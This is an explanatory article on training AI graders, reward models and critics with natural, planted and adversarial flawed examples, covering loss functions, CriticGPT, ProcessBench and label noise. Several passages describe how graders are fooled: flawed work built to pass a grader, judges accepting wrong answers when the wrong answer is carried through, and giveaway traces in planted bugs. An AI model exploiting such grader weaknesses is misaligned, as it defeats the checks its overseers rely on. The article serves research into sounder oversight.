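# Flawed examples in the training of AI graders and critics

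## How is a grader trained, and what can good examples alone not teach it?

An AI grader is a model that assesses work, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, a computer program or an argument, most often produced by another AI model. Developers train graders on examples and deliberately include many flawed ones. Some contain natural errors, which a model or a person made while trying to do the task well. Some contain planted errors, which a person, a rule or a model inserted into correct work. Others are adversarial examples, flawed work that someone made or selected because a grader accepts it. Much of the research concerns how well training on planted errors prepares a grader to catch natural ones, and how much flawed work a grader needs.

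### Kinds of grader and their uses

A reward model reads a piece of work and returns a number. An outcome reward model returns one number for the whole solution, while a process reward model returns one for each step. A judge is a language model that reads one or more answers and writes a verdict, usually after some reasoning. A critic is a language model that describes in writing what is wrong with an answer. The same language model can often act as a judge or a critic, depending on the prompt.

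A grader can choose among answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct. They multiplied these probabilities to score each solution, then kept the highest-scoring one for each problem. The chosen solution reached the right answer on 78.2% of the problems. To train the model, they had people label about 800,000 steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

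A developer can also use a grader's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring attempts more likely. If the problem has a known answer, a simple answer check can supply the reward. But Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* that when every attempt at a hard problem ends in a wrong answer, every attempt earns the same reward, and training methods that compare attempts with one another get no signal. Scores for single steps can still separate an attempt that failed in its last line from one that failed in its first. However, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) note in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a model that revises its work in response to a grader soon produces solutions unlike those in the grader's training set, and guarantees about the grader's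 accuracy then no longer hold.

Graders help human reviewers too. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in model-written solutions, many of them to Olympiad problems. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers eventually gave them reference solutions. A critic can shorten this work, because a specific objection ("the tax is missing") is usually quicker to confirm than to find.

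### Four solutions to one problem

A coat costs $80. The shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax. What does the buyer pay?

| Solution | Working | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 × 0.75 = 60; 60 × 1.10 = 66 | $66 | Sound |
| Near miss | 25% off and 10% on make 15% off; 80 × 0.85 = 68 | $68 | Flawed |
| Tax-first | 80 × 1.10 = 88; 88 × 0.75 = 66 | $66 | Sound but unusual |
| Lucky | 25% of 80 is 14; 80 − 14 = 66; no tax added | $66 | Flawed |

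A near miss is a flawed example that differs from a sound one only in the detail that makes it wrong. Here the detail is combining the two percentages into one. The tax applies to the reduced price, so it is $6 rather than $8, which accounts for the extra $2.

Several plausible shortcuts fail on this set. A grader that checks only the final answer passes the lucky solution. One that compares the working with a model answer wrongly flags the tax-first solution. One that checks only the arithmetic passes the near miss, since 80 × 0.85 is 68. To judge all four solutions correctly, a grader must have learned that successive percentages multiply, that the order of multiplication makes no difference, that a quarter of 80 is 20, and that a solution must answer the whole question.

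Models sometimes reach the correct final answer through flawed steps, especially on harder problems. Among model-written solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found at least one flawed step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets they drew on. Outcome labels based on an answer check therefore contain mistakes, and more of them as problems get harder. Lightman and colleagues saw the effect on training in a smaller experiment, where they trained outcome reward models on identical solutions labelled either by final answer or by their large process reward model. The process reward model's labels produced noticeably better graders.

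### The two basic losses

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. For labelled steps the usual loss is binary cross-entropy. Let y_i be 1 if step i is sound and 0 if it is flawed, and let p_i be the grader's probability that the step is sound, given the problem and the steps before it. For a solution with n labelled steps, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, give the loss as

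L = −(1/n) Σ [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each step. If the grader gives a flawed step a 0.9 probability of being correct, that step adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum. If the probability is 0.1, the step adds only about 0.1. In use, the grader reports the first step whose probability falls below a threshold, usually 0.5. An outcome reward model can use the same loss with a single label for the whole solution.

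Labels usually stop at the first flawed step. In the near miss, the step that nets the percentages gets a 0 and the multiplication after it gets no label, because it is unclear whether a valid step from a false premise should count as correct. Gan and colleagues object that current reasoning models often notice and repair their own mistakes, so a solution with an early error may end up sound. At each step, their process reward model estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid argument and the probability that it repairs a broken one. It beat a widely used process reward model by an average of 5.6% when each guided a search through possible solutions.

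The pairwise loss needs no absolute labels. It takes a sound and a flawed answer to the same problem, and the grader gives each a score r:

L = −log σ(r_sound − r_flawed), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the sound answer is better. If the standard solution and the near miss get equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss drops to 0.13 if the standard solution scores two points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Pairs that the grader already separates widely contribute little to further training, which matters when deciding how subtle a flawed example should be. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a grader trained this way learns to rank answers but does not learn what score should count as a pass.

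### When every label is "sound"

Without flawed examples, the pairwise loss has no worse solution to compare with the better one. A developer could pair two sound solutions, but would have to label one of them as worse. A grader that learned to rank the standard solution above the tax-first one would have learned to prefer the familiar approach.

Cross-entropy can still be computed when every y_i is 1, but a grader can then minimize it by always answering "sound". The second term vanishes and the loss becomes −(1/n) Σ log p_i, which is zero when every p_i is 1, whatever the steps contain. Training also pushes the grader toward that answer. If z is the grader's raw output and p = σ(z), the derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y. This is always negative when y is 1, so every example pushes the output up. A grader built on a capable language model may start out able to tell the near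 miss from the standard solution, but this loss does not train it to use that ability.

With flawed examples in the training set, a grader can no longer do well by giving every solution the same answer. If two of the four coat solutions are labelled sound and two flawed, the lowest loss a constant answer can reach is 0.69, by giving each solution a 0.5 probability of being sound. A grader with a lower loss must treat some solutions differently from others, though it might do so for a bad reason, such as length or phrasing.

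Another way to use sound examples is to model what good work looks like and flag whatever fits the model poorly. A language model trained on thousands of sound coat solutions would assign a probability to each new one. The tax-first solution would probably score low, since few people add tax before a discount. The lucky solution uses ordinary phrases and arrives at the ordinary answer, so a single wrong number might lower its score only a little. The score measures how unusual the work is, so it indicates error only to the extent that mistakes are rarer than unconventional methods.

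Majority voting picks the most common final answer among many samples, on the assumption that it is the right one. Lightman and colleagues used it as a baseline. On 45 problems from an advanced school calculus exam, voting over 100 samples found the right answer 80.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for their process reward model. On 84 harder problems from American mathematics competitions, the figures were 32.8% and 53.2%. The right answer was often among the samples but was not the most common one.

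### Near misses, and a theorem about good examples

Patrick Winston's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), approached the problem with toy blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how his program learned the concept of an arch. The teacher first shows it a block resting on two uprights. The program stores a network of relations, such as which block supports which, but one example doesn't show which relations matter. The teacher then shows a scene in which the uprights touch and labels it "not an arch". The program compares the two networks, finds that contact is the difference, and adds a rule against it. After a scene without the support relations, also labelled "not an arch", the program makes support a requirement. Finally, the teacher shows an arch with a wedge on top, and the program widens its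 description of the top piece from "brick" to "prism", the smallest class it has that covers both shapes.

In *Lecture 15*, given later at MIT, Winston said that, as a general rule, sound examples always loosen the description and near misses always tighten it. The near miss must differ in only one respect, because with several differences the program cannot determine which one matters. The coat near miss meets this condition, but the lucky solution does not because it contains both an arithmetic slip and an omission.

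Winston's program also had help that a modern grader lacks. Its vocabulary already included "touches" and "supports" as single items, and a teacher chose its scenes. Minsky and Papert warn that examples in the wrong order could mislead it irreparably. A neural network adjusts very many parameters slightly after each batch of examples, so the idea of a controlled contrast carries over, but the one-step inference does not.

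E. Mark Gold had proved a more general result in 1967. His learner receives sentences from an unknown language, one at a time, and must eventually settle on the right language for good. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains why correct sentences alone may not be enough. Suppose the candidate languages form an endless chain, each containing the one before, and also include the language that combines them all. If the learner settles on the combined language, the sentences it has seen may all belong to a smaller language, which could be the right one. If it never settles on the combined language, it fails when that language is right. The learner can avoid this problem if it also receives non-sentences and every example is labelled. It can then guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with every label so far. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024)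 gives Gold's proof that this method succeeds for any collection of languages that can be listed.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to error detection in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector must eventually decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. If it learns from true statements alone, it can succeed only where Gold's learner can, which rules out most collections. If it also sees false statements labelled as such, it can always succeed. True statements alone cannot rule out a rule that is too broad. If the truth is "even numbers", the candidate "all numbers" fits every even number the detector will ever see, just as a grader that always answers "sound" is right on every sound example.

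This analogy for training graders has limits. Gold's theorem concerns infinite collections with a particular structure, and Johnson points out that an infinite collection of languages with no sentences in common is trivially learnable. The theorem is about success or failure "in the limit" and does not specify how many examples are needed. A grader built on a language model has also been exposed to a great deal of flawed reasoning before its training as a grader begins. The positive half of Karbasi and colleagues' result is also weaker than it sounds, because the detector in their proof waits until a labelled falsehood appears among the model's outputs. It never has to recognise an error that has not already been labelled, which is most of what people want a grader to do.

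Balcan and colleagues count the examples needed to find the right grader in a finite collection. In essence, one of their constructions has 1,000 candidate graders, one of which is right. Each candidate rejects a different one of 1,000 kinds of solution and accepts the rest. A sound solution eliminates only the candidate that rejects its kind, so after 250 sound examples at least 750 candidates remain. A single flawed solution would identify the right candidate, because all the others would accept it.

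The same paper shows that sound examples alone can train a cautious grader, which accepts a solution only if every candidate that the examples have not ruled out accepts it. If the right candidate is on the list, this grader never passes flawed work, but it flags sound work of kinds it has not yet learned to accept, such as the tax-first solution. In the worst case, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, but some collections need far fewer. If soundness means using only steps from some unknown subset of n possible ones, there are 2^n candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n. A manageable number of good examples can therefore teach a grader to be careful where good work follows a narrow and regular pattern, though it is not obvious that mathematical reasoning in ordinary language does.

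### Counting a grader's mistakes

A false acceptance is flawed work that the grader passes, and a false alarm is sound work that it flags. Suppose a grader reads 100 solutions to problems like the coat one:

| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 30 | 10 (false acceptances) | 40 |
| Sound | 6 (false alarms) | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 30 out of 36, or 83%. Recall is the share of real errors that the grader reports, 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of flawed work in the pile, so the same grader would have lower precision on a pile with fewer errors.

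All these figures depend on where the developer sets the pass mark. Discrimination, which is how reliably the grader ranks sound work above flawed work, does not depend on it. If a grader gives 0.95 to the standard solution, 0.70 to the tax-first one, 0.60 to the near miss and 0.55 to the lucky one, its discrimination is perfect because both sound solutions outrank both flawed ones. But a pass mark of 0.5 would accept all four, and a mark of 0.8 would raise a false alarm on the tax-first solution. Choosing the best of several answers requires only a good ranking, but deciding which answers to send to a human reviewer also requires a sensible pass mark.

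ProcessBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is a standard test for process reward models. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the grader must identify the first flawed step or report that there is none. Labelling the solutions was laborious, and the researchers discarded about 30% of them because annotators could not agree. Even among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the sound ones but only 47.8% of the flawed ones.

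The score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of a grader's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and its accuracy on fully correct solutions (b). Suppose the grader in the table pointed to the wrong step in 6 of the 30 flawed solutions it flagged. Its accuracy is then 24 out of 40, or 60%, on flawed solutions and 90% on correct ones, so its score is 72%. A grader that passes every solution has accuracies of 0% and 100% and scores zero, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. Zheng and colleagues call their measure F1, but elsewhere F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the two are not comparable.

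"False positive" is even easier to misread. Lightman and colleagues use it for solutions that pass an answer check because they reach the right answer, despite wrong reasoning, and Balcan and colleagues use it for faulty reasoning that a grader accepts. Both mean false acceptances. In papers that treat errors as the thing to detect, as a medical test treats a disease, a false positive is a sound step that the grader flags as wrong. A low false-positive rate can therefore describe a grader that rarely accepts errors or one that rarely flags sound steps, depending on how the paper defines "positive".

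## How are mistakes planted in correct work?

Someone who plants an error in a correct solution already knows where the mistake is. The ProcessBench annotators had to search each solution for its first mistake, and they often disagreed. If a developer changes the first line of the standard coat solution to 80 × 0.75 = 62, they can label it "wrong from step 1" and describe the fault without searching for it. They also have the correct original, so they can use the two nearly identical solutions as a pair for the pairwise loss.

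People, rules and prompted models differ in how much each example costs, how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones, and how far a developer can trust the labels that come with them.

### Planting by hand: CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI paid contractors, from the same pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, to insert a subtle bug into model-written code and then explain it as if they had caught it in code review. In the paper's example, a function that should return n separate empty lists instead returns n references to a single list, so a change to one shows up in all of them.

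The researchers also asked contractors to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They did not enforce this strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. The researchers updated the critic twice during collection, so contractors tested some bugs against ChatGPT and others against an early version of CriticGPT.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the spoiled code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug description. Knowing the bug, the contractor rated each critique on whether it caught that bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored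 highly. Most of the reported results also use a search that generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward score for every passage it flags, and keeps the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also invent more.

The researchers took natural errors from code that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. On this code, the paper reports that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), cites the ChatGPT comparison, rounded to 63%. On planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made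 fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the library the code used.

Critics also improve with more computing power. The researchers trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ChatGPT models of the same sizes that were only prompted for a critique. They estimate that ChatGPT would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT. They call the extrapolation naive, and it covers only planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on.

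A person had already caught every natural error in the main test, so that test could not show whether the critic finds errors that people miss. The researchers came closer in another experiment, where they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without a critique, the rating fell as low only 6% of the time. Part of this gap comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Reading a critique could also sway a rater toward a lower score. Still, the critic found hundreds of errors that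 a human rater had missed, in a kind of work it had barely trained on.

The other 76% of CriticGPT's reports led to no such downgrade, and false alarms were its main weakness. It invented problems and nitpicked less than ChatGPT but far more than people, and the researchers describe the absolute rate as still quite high. Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, because a longer list is more likely to include the true fault. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, produced fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone but more than unaided contractors. Other contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided ones about 60% of the time.

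In an experiment with an early critic, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem was correct, and critiques did not significantly help them. The planted bugs were also more severe than natural ones and harder for people to spot. Without the search, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

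### Better labels or more errors?

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without the planted bugs, using only comparisons between critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main results because the researchers used GPT-4 instead of the contractors for the evaluations.

The researchers suspect that these critics did worse because human raters ranked critiques inconsistently, rather than because the critics saw fewer errors, since many ChatGPT answers contain no severe bug. Two contractors comparing critiques of unmodified code often disagree about which is better, because neither has a list of the bugs, some claims are too obscure to check, and style influences the choice. They agree more often when they have a description of a known bug, and most often when judging only whether a critique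 caught that bug. Inconsistent rankings produce a poor reward model, which then trains a poor critic. If this is right, a planted bug is useful partly because it gives the human rater a known error to check critiques against.

The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because removing the planted bugs also removed the descriptions that served as answer keys for the raters. It may also have left much less training data. Based on the paper's token counts, there were about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones. Cleaner tests would either plant bugs as before but hide their descriptions from the raters, or give raters descriptions of natural bugs. If better rankings account for most of the gain, a natural bug with a good description should be nearly as useful as a planted one, although it has to be found first. The distinction matters less for a process reward model,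 which can learn directly from the label on each step and needs no human ranking of critiques.

### Planting by rule: symbolic logic

Researchers can plant thousands of errors with almost no effort by applying a rule. The simplest rules change a number or swap an operator. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) uses a more careful rule for logic, where software can check every step.

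Their program first builds a correct chain of deductions, using a symbolic prover to confirm that each step follows from the facts and rules so far. It then picks a step and applies an error that suits the rule used there. If the prover finds that the false conclusion follows from the earlier steps, the program discards the example. Otherwise, it reworks all later steps as though the false conclusion were true. Finally, a language model translates both chains into ordinary English, using the same characters and background story so that the two versions differ mainly in their reasoning.

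The training set has 20,000 examples with 11 types of error:

| Error | What the spoiled step does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive "or" read as "same" | "Exactly one of A and B is true", A is false; concludes that B is false | 3,610 |
| Exclusive "or" read as ordinary "or" | Same rule, A is true; concludes that B is true | 3,609 |
| "And" confused with "or" | "A or B", A is true; concludes that B must be true as well | 3,598 |
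| Dropped condition | Treats "A and B" as true when only one of them is | 1,934 |
| Misused implication | "If A then B", B is false; concludes that A is true | 1,466 |
| Converse | "If A then B", B is true; concludes that A is true | 1,299 |
| Redundant step | Derives a fact that the chain has already established | 1,185 |
| Circular reference | Two steps each rely on the other | 946 |
| Partial evaluation | Looks at one part of a compound statement and guesses another | 913 |
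| Missing prerequisite | Applies a rule before establishing a fact it needs | 869 |
| Vacuous truth | "If A then B", A is false; changes the value of B anyway | 571 |

The first three types make up 54% of the set, largely because the program's rule templates produce them easily. The choice did not depend on how often language models make these mistakes. The redundant steps are also questionable as errors, since repeating a valid deduction does not weaken the argument. A grader trained on them may learn to mark wordy but sound work as wrong.

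Some of the spoiled chains are useful in a way that simple number changes are not, because they reach the correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. In one published example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the spoiled chain skips a deduction that a later step depends on, yet it ends with the same conclusion as the sound chain. An answer check would pass this chain, but its label marks the exact step where the reasoning fails.

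Chi and Wang trained two small process reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen, and had each pick the best of eight solutions to problems from seven logic benchmarks. When the trained models picked instead of the original ones, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen. A publicly available version of Qwen adapted to mathematics reached 61.0%, so little of Qwen's gain is due to anything special about the planted errors.

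The Llama result is harder to interpret because the reported scores for majority voting are inconsistent. Chi and Wang give voting an average of 57.4%, below their grader, but the seven scores they list for it average 60.9%, which would put it ahead. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. On a benchmark of reasoning about time, voting scores 72.0%, while an "oracle" that succeeds whenever any of the eight answers is right scores 60.4%, which is impossible. The Qwen figures are consistent and put voting at 54.0%, well below the grader.

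The Llama grader also improved on ProcessBench, whose solutions contain natural mathematical errors. Its average score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 planted examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. That is still a poor score, but the training contained no mathematics. The planted errors were not easy to find. On 100 of the spoiled chains, GPT-5 identified the first error 57.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 82.5% of the time.

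### Planting by prompt, with and without experts

Few rules can produce a convincing mistake outside logic and arithmetic, but a developer can ask a language model to write one. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a benchmark of flawed research papers, by having models list the main claims of 623 machine-learning papers and then rewrite passages to undermine each claim. Early attempts often produced superficial or stylistic mistakes, and models sometimes refused to write false science. After the researchers improved the prompt, three graduate-level annotators helped to check a sample. They accepted 53 of 59 errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 by GPT-5 as genuine.

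Subtle errors were harder to get. Xi and colleagues discarded an error if a fresh copy of the model that wrote it judged it too easy or found it. After this and some technical checks, 32% of Gemini's 4,025 errors survived, but only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 did. GPT-5 was also the best of the five models tested at finding the errors, so its lower survival rate does not necessarily mean that it wrote worse ones. Filtering of this kind means that each usable example takes more work to produce, even though the model can easily write a first draft.

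Experts can improve the drafts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for testing graders and critics, three of them with planted errors. For the hardest, GPT-4 drafted misleading solutions to 198 graduate-level science questions. Experts, most with doctorates, then tried to make each solution good enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. They changed 165 and accepted 33 as they were. In 19 cases the researchers had to alter the answer choices, most often because the expert could not argue convincingly for any of the existing wrong answers.

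In a second dataset, GPT-4 planted errors in worked solutions to university-level mathematics and science problems. The researchers reviewed and revised the results by hand and kept only 95 of the 187 problems. They dropped problems where the original solution was wrong or too brief to check, or where GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. Four of the altered solutions reached the right answer by coincidence. For the third dataset, GPT-4 planted bugs in programs, and the researchers kept only those that failed the original test cases.

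The science dataset also shows that the location of a planted error can be debatable. Recchia and colleagues gave a language model the correct solution and the flawed one together and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the experts' in only 74% of cases, compared with 93% for the university-level problems. Some of the mismatches may be the model's failures, but the researchers see them as a sign of real ambiguity. An expert who rewrites a whole argument to make it persuasive may introduce several flaws that a careful reader could call the first mistake.

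### How real do the errors look?

The errors that are easiest to plant are usually the least realistic. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested this on code for digital circuits. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs, each in three versions: a correct one, one with a natural bug written by a model, and one with a bug planted by a rule that changed a single operator. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the natural bug 28 times and the planted bug 9 times. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a natural bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. The reviewers rejected the correct versions about equally often in both comparisons, so greater suspicion does not explain the difference.

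Another approach is to get a model to make mistakes without asking it to. *BugPilot* (2025) has a coding agent add a feature to a program and keeps the result if it breaks existing tests. Models trained to fix these accidental bugs did 2% better than models trained on deliberate ones, with half as many training examples. But the developer gives up control. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) notes that adding features produces realistic bugs but often yields no usable bug at all. Its own method reverses real bug fixes to train a model to reintroduce the kinds of faults that programmers removed. Accidental bugs also lack the automatic label that makes planting attractive, since a failed test shows that something is wrong but not where.

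A genuine error can still be a poor training example. *RXSynth* (2026), a collection of bugs in Java programs, cites earlier work in which a small set of planted bugs, chosen because they resembled real ones, outperformed a larger unfiltered set. The title of *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) suggests that realism may matter even more when teaching a model to correct itself.

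### Checking a planted error

An edit meant to plant a mistake may leave the work correct. For example, a rule that swaps two operations would turn the standard coat solution into the tax-first one and label it flawed, even though it is also correct. In logic problems, a prover can rule this out. *CECOR* (2026), by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, plants errors in factual claims and uses a filter to keep only the examples in which the altered claim contradicts the original evidence.

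Research papers have no such test. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used one model to plant errors in papers and another to remove edits that looked like typos or changed nothing of substance, such as a new parameter value that still met the stated bound. They audited 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. They also warn that errors written and filtered by models may be easy for models to notice.

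Even a failed test doesn't prove that a planted bug is real. In Mahmud's original set of 120 circuit designs, six "buggy" versions turned out to be equivalent to the correct ones and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss. A grader trained on labels like these would learn to reject correct work.

A second danger is that later steps give the error away. If the first line of the coat solution says 62 and the next still begins with 60 × 1.10, a grader can flag the solution by noticing that the numbers differ, without working out what 25% off means. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, show how much such a mismatch can matter. They took 720 solutions with correct answers and made several edited copies of each by replacing numbers. Three judges then decided whether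 to accept each copy:

| Version of the solution | V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted a wrong answer more often when it was carried through the whole solution than when it appeared only at the end, although the first version contains more false statements. They therefore caught some wrong answers only because the answer did not match the reasoning. R1-distill showed the opposite pattern and accepted most wrong answers in either form. Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no effect on any of the judges, but the researchers did not check whether later steps used that number, so some of these edits may have been harmless.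 These general-purpose judges had not been trained on such edits. Training a grader on them would strongly reward detecting the mismatch instead of checking the mathematics.

Chi and Wang's recalculation of later steps removes this clue. Zhu and colleagues alter one reasoning step at a time, then rewrite the whole claim as a single fluent sentence. But recalculation creates another regularity, because the error always carries through to the end of the chain, whereas Gan and colleagues observe that current reasoning models often detect and correct their mistakes.

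The third danger is that a planted mistake can leave a trace in the style of the work. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) gives crude examples from DebugBench, a collection of bugs that GPT-4 planted. Some programs contain a comment announcing the bug, and one sets a variable to the words "bug introduction". A grader could learn to search for such phrases and score well on similar examples without learning anything about code.

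Human experts can look for subtler traces. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) compared 100 of its own planted bugs with 100 from DebugBench and found no evidence that experts could reliably tell planted bugs from natural ones. But the paper describes DebugBench as synthetic, so the experts may have been comparing two sets of planted bugs. People can also miss statistical patterns that a neural network would pick up in training.

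To check whether the planted bugs had a giveaway, McAleese and colleagues trained neural networks of various sizes, called "discriminators", to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. If the bugs shared a simple trace, such as odd spacing, even a small model should have learned to spot it. But small models did poorly, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. An obvious giveaway is therefore unlikely, but a subtle one is still possible, because a large discriminator might succeed by recognising a contractor's habits rather than by understanding the bug.

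The critics' own results are also somewhat reassuring. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they were evidently not relying on the same clues. A critic also has to say what the bug is, which a trace of style would not reveal. A reward model that returns only a number does not have to identify the bug, so a hidden trace in its training data could do more damage.

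## How close to correct should a flawed example be?

A planted error can be too obvious to teach a grader much, even if nothing in the style gives it away. If a flawed solution to the coat problem ends with a price of $6,600, a capable grader soon learns to reject it, and more examples of that kind add almost nothing. Nearly correct examples stay informative for longer, but they are harder to label correctly.

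### How the loss weights a pair

Let m be the margin between the two scores in a pair, r_sound − r_flawed. The pairwise loss is −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule, the gradient for the grader's parameters is

∇L = −σ(−m) × (∇r_sound − ∇r_flawed)

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the sound answer's score relative to the flawed one's, and σ(−m) scales the pair's update in that direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. In those terms, σ(−m) is the probability the grader currently assigns to the wrong ranking, so each pair counts in proportion to how wrong the grader is about it.

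| What the grader does with the pair | Margin m | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the sound answer far above the flawed one | 5 | 0.007 |
| Ranks it moderately above | 2 | 0.12 |
| Cannot tell them apart | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moderately prefers the flawed answer | −2 | 0.88 |
| Strongly prefers the flawed answer | −5 | 0.993 |

One pair at a margin of 0 has as much weight as about 75 pairs at a margin of 5. Easy pairs are still useful at first, because a new grader scores everything about alike, so every pair starts with a weight near 0.5. The weight of the easy pairs then drops quickly. Difficulty therefore depends on the grader and its stage of training, and examples that were hard in the first hour may be easy by the tenth. One response is to have an opponent produce new flawed work as the grader improves.

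How close two answers are in wording also doesn't determine how close they are in score. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test of reward models, gives an example about Schrödinger's cat. One answer correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the first 4.48 and the second 4.47. A third answer repeated the mistake and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, so it was harder to reject than the shorter wrong answer, although its wording is further from the correct answer's.

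The bracket in the gradient also matters. When two solutions are nearly identical, most of what they share contributes equally to both scores and cancels out, leaving mainly the detail that differs. This is the closest a neural network comes to Winston's one-difference lesson. But if the grader's internal representation barely reflects that detail, the bracket is small, and even a weight of 0.5 produces little change. The weight therefore shows which pairs the grader has finished learning from, but the grader may learn little or nothing from the rest.

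### When the hard example is mislabelled

The same weighting magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose a developer's rule wrongly labels the tax-first solution as flawed and pairs it with the standard one. A good grader gives both solutions about the same score, so the margin is near 0 and the weight near 0.5. The same grader's margin on correctly labelled pairs may be 5 or more. If 1% of the pairs are mislabelled like this and the other 99% have a margin of 5, the mislabelled pairs carry about 43% of the total weight.

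More training does not solve this problem, because no mathematical fact separates the two solutions. The grader can lower its loss only by using some other difference, such as the order of the operations.

A reversed label is worse. If the answer key wrongly gives $68, the near miss is labelled sound and the standard solution flawed. A grader that correctly separates them by five points then has a margin of −5, and the pair gets a weight of 0.993, about 150 times that of a correctly labelled pair with the same gap. The pair therefore pushes a better grader harder in the wrong direction. Cross-entropy has the same weakness, because its derivative is p − y. If a grader is 99% sure that a step is sound but the step is labelled flawed, the derivative is 0.99, close to the maximum.

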